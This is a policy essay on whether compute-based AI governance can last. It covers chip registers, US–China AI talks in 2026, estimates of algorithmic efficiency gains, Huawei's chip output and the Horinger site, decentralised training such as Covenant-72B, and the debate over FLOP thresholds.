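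South Korea's memory makers could provide a second count of advanced chips, because every one needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Netherlands and Japan could tell inspectors where new chipmaking machines go, and could allow deliveries only to fabs that are monitored. The United States could force some of this through the foreign direct product rule. The Match Act takes that approach, with negotiation before compulsion. But if US allies joined an agreement under threat, China would have good reason to doubt that the inspectors were neutral.

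Scher and Thiergart note that export controls help verification by keeping chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part. But the controls also make China less likely to cooperate, because a register of every chip would also help the United States enforce them.

### The US–China dialogue so far

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, though about narrower subjects. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to a Chinese official whose remarks to reporters appear in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later they announced both a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

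The plan for the next round, in Shenzhen in November, was to share testing methods and set up direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

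None of these accounts mentions counting chips, inspecting data centres or limiting training. An incident channel could still be a useful start, because it requires each side to decide what it is willing to tell the other. But Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called chip restrictions a separate matter and said the government was tightening them. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the day the two presidents met.

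## Whether control over compute will last

A chip register or a treaty with China would take years to set up. Either is worth the effort only if dangerous models continue to need large numbers of chips that few companies can make. Better training methods, Chinese chip production, training over the internet, and the release of finished models for anyone to run could all weaken control over compute. Shortages of memory, power and chipmaking machines help preserve it.

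### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers need less compute every year to train a model of a given ability, because researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. The size of this reduction is hard to measure. The usual figure, which Scher and Thiergart also use, is a factor of about 3 a year. It comes from data on pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now add afterwards.

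Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute as long as methods and data stay the same:

**C = k log F + b**

C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The number k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b rises as methods improve. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta trained each generation in much the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

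e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

Much of the uncertainty is in k, with only four models in each generation. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher numbers. MIRI is a Californian institute that studies risks from advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the author tracked the least compute needed to reach each level of capability and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median fall across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60. The author expects a factor of only about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

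Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of progress in pretraining, with error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300. Its author guesses 10, probably between 2 and 50, but admits that his guess could easily change. One reason to distrust the highest estimates is that developers tune newer models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

If the compute requirement falls by a factor r each year, it takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years to fall tenfold. That is how long a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the point at which the American state laws begin, will take to need only 10²⁵:

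| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the estimate covers | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Most capable models, central estimate | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | Catching up, median | 10 months |
| 60 times | Catching up, weighted average | 7 months |

A year-long training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 8,000 H100s and costs about $170 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. A year-long run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 800 H100s and costs $17 million, which a medium-sized company could afford. That smaller run is also close to the amount of compute that an operator abroad can rent to a Chinese company without an American licence. Chips are also getting cheaper, so the cost falls faster than the table suggests. Scher and Thiergart conclude that authorities who want to detect a given capability must either monitor a lot of compute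 from the start or monitor more and more over time.

### Why the frontier still needs more chips

Frontier developers use these savings to train better models, because a company that stopped improving its models would soon have many competitors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year at the same time, a frontier developer gains as much each year as it would from 30 times more compute with no improvement in efficiency.

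Some of the improvements also seem to work only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to this one change. If that is right, a developer with few chips gets much less out of a decade of research than one with many. But I think the evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10²³, which is 100,000 times more compute.

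Followers also depend on leaders through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability for 3% of its training compute. Somebody had to pay for the larger model first, so the fast catch-up rates partly reflect how easily followers can learn from leaders' models.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will keep covering the newest frontier models as long as developers keep scaling up, but it will stop marking the point where a particular danger begins. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 can help someone attack a power grid, a model trained with far less compute will probably be able to do the same by 2028.

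### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI measures Chinese chip output in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei would make about a quarter as many. But the average Huawei chip is about 0.6 times as fast as an H100, while the average Nvidia chip is almost 4 times as fast. Huawei would therefore produce 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million, making Huawei's output less than 4% of Nvidia's.

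Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will need smuggled memory or supplies from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, worth over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

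Lithography limits the processors in a similar way. Without EUV machines, China's largest foundry, SMIC, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slow and spoils more chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030. Its best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes SMIC's yields as poor, especially for large chips. Huawei seems to have responded by shrinking each of the two processors in its package from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. In the simple yield model, with 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the smaller size raises the share of good processors from 14% to 30%, but each processor has less computing power.

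Outsiders have underestimated Huawei's output before. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the head of BIS estimated in mid-2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced chips that year. SemiAnalysis counted 805,000, about four times as many. Stockpiled foreign parts may explain some of the difference, but a forecast of 1% for 2028 also deserves caution because it depends on estimates of how fast CXMT will expand.

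### From chips to training runs

Half of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 are Ascend 950PRs, which are of little use for training. Huawei designed them for processing users' prompts and gave them slower memory instead of HBM. If developers can't train on them efficiently, about 500,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents are left for training.

Software problems reduce the amount of usable compute further. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu, whose own training documents mention Huawei's chips, but many developers disclose nothing, so others may use them too. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000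 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham examines this claim, among others, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If it is true, the software problem is already shrinking.

Epoch AI's November 2026 study estimates the computing capacity of Chinese chips at one site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The researchers estimated the site's power from satellite images and used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips it held. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) converts these to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for the computing equipment and a cost of $6.4 billion.

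That is only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but at 40% of peak speed, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks and one the size of Grok 4's in six months. If poor software halved that speed, the larger run would take a year. Horinger could therefore already train a model above the American threshold if Huawei gave the whole site to one developer and its three working buildings could operate as one machine, neither of which can be confirmed from satellite images.

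Horinger is growing too slowly to keep pace with the largest sites. Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an increase of about 75% in 18 months. Epoch AI also finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both trends continued, Horinger would have about 2% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028.

Horinger also uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 65% more than H100s would. This is why China looks stronger when analysts measure its compute in electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's place in AI, puts China's share of the world total at 11.5% in gigawatts but around 5% in H100-equivalents. China's absolute amount of compute is no better known than its share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents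 from demand, and a companion article reached nearly the same number by counting chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. This agreement is only limited support for the figure, because the demand estimate depends on the assumption that 20% of the chips are busy at any moment. The range its author considers plausible, 10 to 30%, would give between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

### Training over the internet

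Detecting a large training run through satellite images, power permits and operator reports depends on the run happening in one place, or a few. According to *Agora* (2026), standard training needs very fast connections in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. Several research groups are trying to train models without any of the three.

The largest published training run over ordinary internet connections appears to be that of *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant supplied a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and could join or leave during the run without anyone's approval. Each server trained on its own for a while before sharing an update, which the software compressed by a factor of more than 146. At 2 bytes per parameter, an uncompressed update would be 144 gigabytes.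 Compression reduces it to about one gigabyte, which a 500-megabit-per-second connection can send in about 16 seconds.

By the usual formula, the run took

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is a twentieth of the European threshold, less than a two-hundredth of the American one and about a thousandth of Grok 4's training run. The paper reports that the model performs comparably to models of similar scale trained in conventional data centres, but this doesn't show that the method would work with a thousand times more compute. A much larger model wouldn't fit on one eight-chip server, so participants would need bigger machines and have to send bigger updates.

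Companies can also split a training run among their own sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, all of which it owned and connected with its own network. A regulator could still find the operator and the developer, because Google was both.

Training over the internet would be harder to police, since a state law that places duties on "the developer" may not fit a changing group of volunteers in several countries. It would also weaken the proposed cap on traffic between groups of chips. It weakens export controls much less. The participants in Covenant-72B still needed B200s, which were subject to the same licensing rules and would appear in the same register if one existed.

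### After the training run

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can no longer control the model by blocking its training run. Anyone with a few suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training, and can remove its safeguards or train it further with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

How much this matters depends on how far published models are behind the best private ones. No good direct measurement of that gap exists for dangerous capabilities, but the gap between American and Chinese models is a rough substitute, because Chinese developers publish many of their best models and the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.5 months from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute calculated that America's lead in training compute, about 16 to 1,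 should produce a gap of 13 months, and it attributes the smaller estimated gap to distillation from American models. China has rejected the accusation that its developers do this improperly.

The gap in a particular skill can be much larger than the average. Heffernan also mentions a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, which found it well behind the newest American models at cyberattacks. For governments worried about cyberattacks, the delay may be longer than 6.5 months, though still far shorter than the time most of them need to pass a law.

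Rules that count only training compute also miss what developers gain by using more compute on each answer. Separate answers don't depend on each other, so a company can spread the work of running a model over many small sites. ChinaTalk estimates, with some admitted "vibes-based guessing", that China needs, at a minimum, chips equivalent to about 431,000 H100s for running models and 128,000 for training, so less than a quarter would go to training. Worldwide, most AI compute probably isn't used for frontier developers' work, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

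This shift suits China's chips, because generating an answer depends more on how fast memory can deliver data than on raw calculating speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 to be 1% of Nvidia's when measured by calculating speed, and still only 3.2% when measured by memory speed. A government that controls the supply of chips can limit how many copies of a model a rival runs and how long each one works on a problem, even after the weights are public. So the shift weakens rules about single training runs much more than it weakens export controls, which apply to chips however they are used.

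### What makes control easier

Frontier training is becoming more expensive and harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites with capacities above 800 megawatts each, about the average electricity demand of San Diego. Very few companies can pay for a site that large, and even fewer can get the electricity to run it.

Chip supply isn't keeping up either. Europe 2031 estimates that growth in the world's AI compute has slowed from 3.4 times a year to about 2.2 times, and will slow to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because ASML can't build EUV machines fast enough. Memory is so scarce that, according to Epoch AI, even Nvidia is cutting the amount in its next flagship chip. If the largest training runs kept growing 5 times a year while total compute grew 2.2 times, their share would more than double every year, which can't go on for long.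 Either frontier training slows, or a few companies take an ever larger share of the world's chips, which would give their suppliers and governments even more power over them.

If developers stopped scaling up but methods kept improving, followers would need less compute each year to catch up, and the frontier would stop moving away from them. Shortages strengthen control over who leads but don't stop older capabilities from spreading.

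### The disagreement about thresholds

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability" and considers power, memory and export controls more important than rules about model outputs. She adds that governments must keep updating their controls because limits from 2023 make little sense for 2026 hardware. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also argues for keeping export controls. It estimates that the best American chips are five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

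Rostoum supports her view by claiming that demand for compute has grown about fivefold a year, "well above efficiency gains". That is true if efficiency improves threefold a year, but not if it improves sixfold. Her argument about national competition holds either way, because American developers benefit from better methods too. But it doesn't follow that a fixed FLOP threshold can identify dangerous models.

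Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds can't reliably identify risky models, because the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. The evidence since then mostly supports her. Efficiency gains, distillation and using more computation when answering all let developers get more capable models from smaller training runs. Defenders of thresholds can reply that they only meant them as a first filter, to decide which developers have to test their models, and for that purpose 10²⁶ FLOP still works reasonably well. It picks out the companies that will reach new capabilities first, but not the ones that will reproduce them a year or two later.

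A legislature could lower the threshold every year to keep up as dangerous capabilities take less compute to reproduce. It would then regulate more and more developers, most of them harmless, and inspectors would have to account for almost every hour of computing at every large site. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the smallest amount of compute needed to reproduce a specific dangerous capability and how fast that amount falls. Nobody has yet measured either well.

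To measure how fast the minimum training compute for a given capability is falling, testers would choose a fixed task, such as breaking into a standard simulated network, and give every model the same amount of compute per attempt. For each model that passed, they would add up all the training compute, including reinforcement learning, and note separately whether the model had learned from a larger one's answers. If the minimum fell by a factor of 3 each year, a compute threshold would remain useful for about two years, long enough for a legislature to revise it. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, the threshold would be out of date before most bills could pass, and governments would do better to test models directly and limit the total supply of chips.

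Existing estimates can't settle this question, because they rely on general tests and mostly leave out compute used after pretraining, figures developers rarely publish. Data on models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would show how fast that threshold is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, but the American state laws require nothing from developers whose models stay below it.
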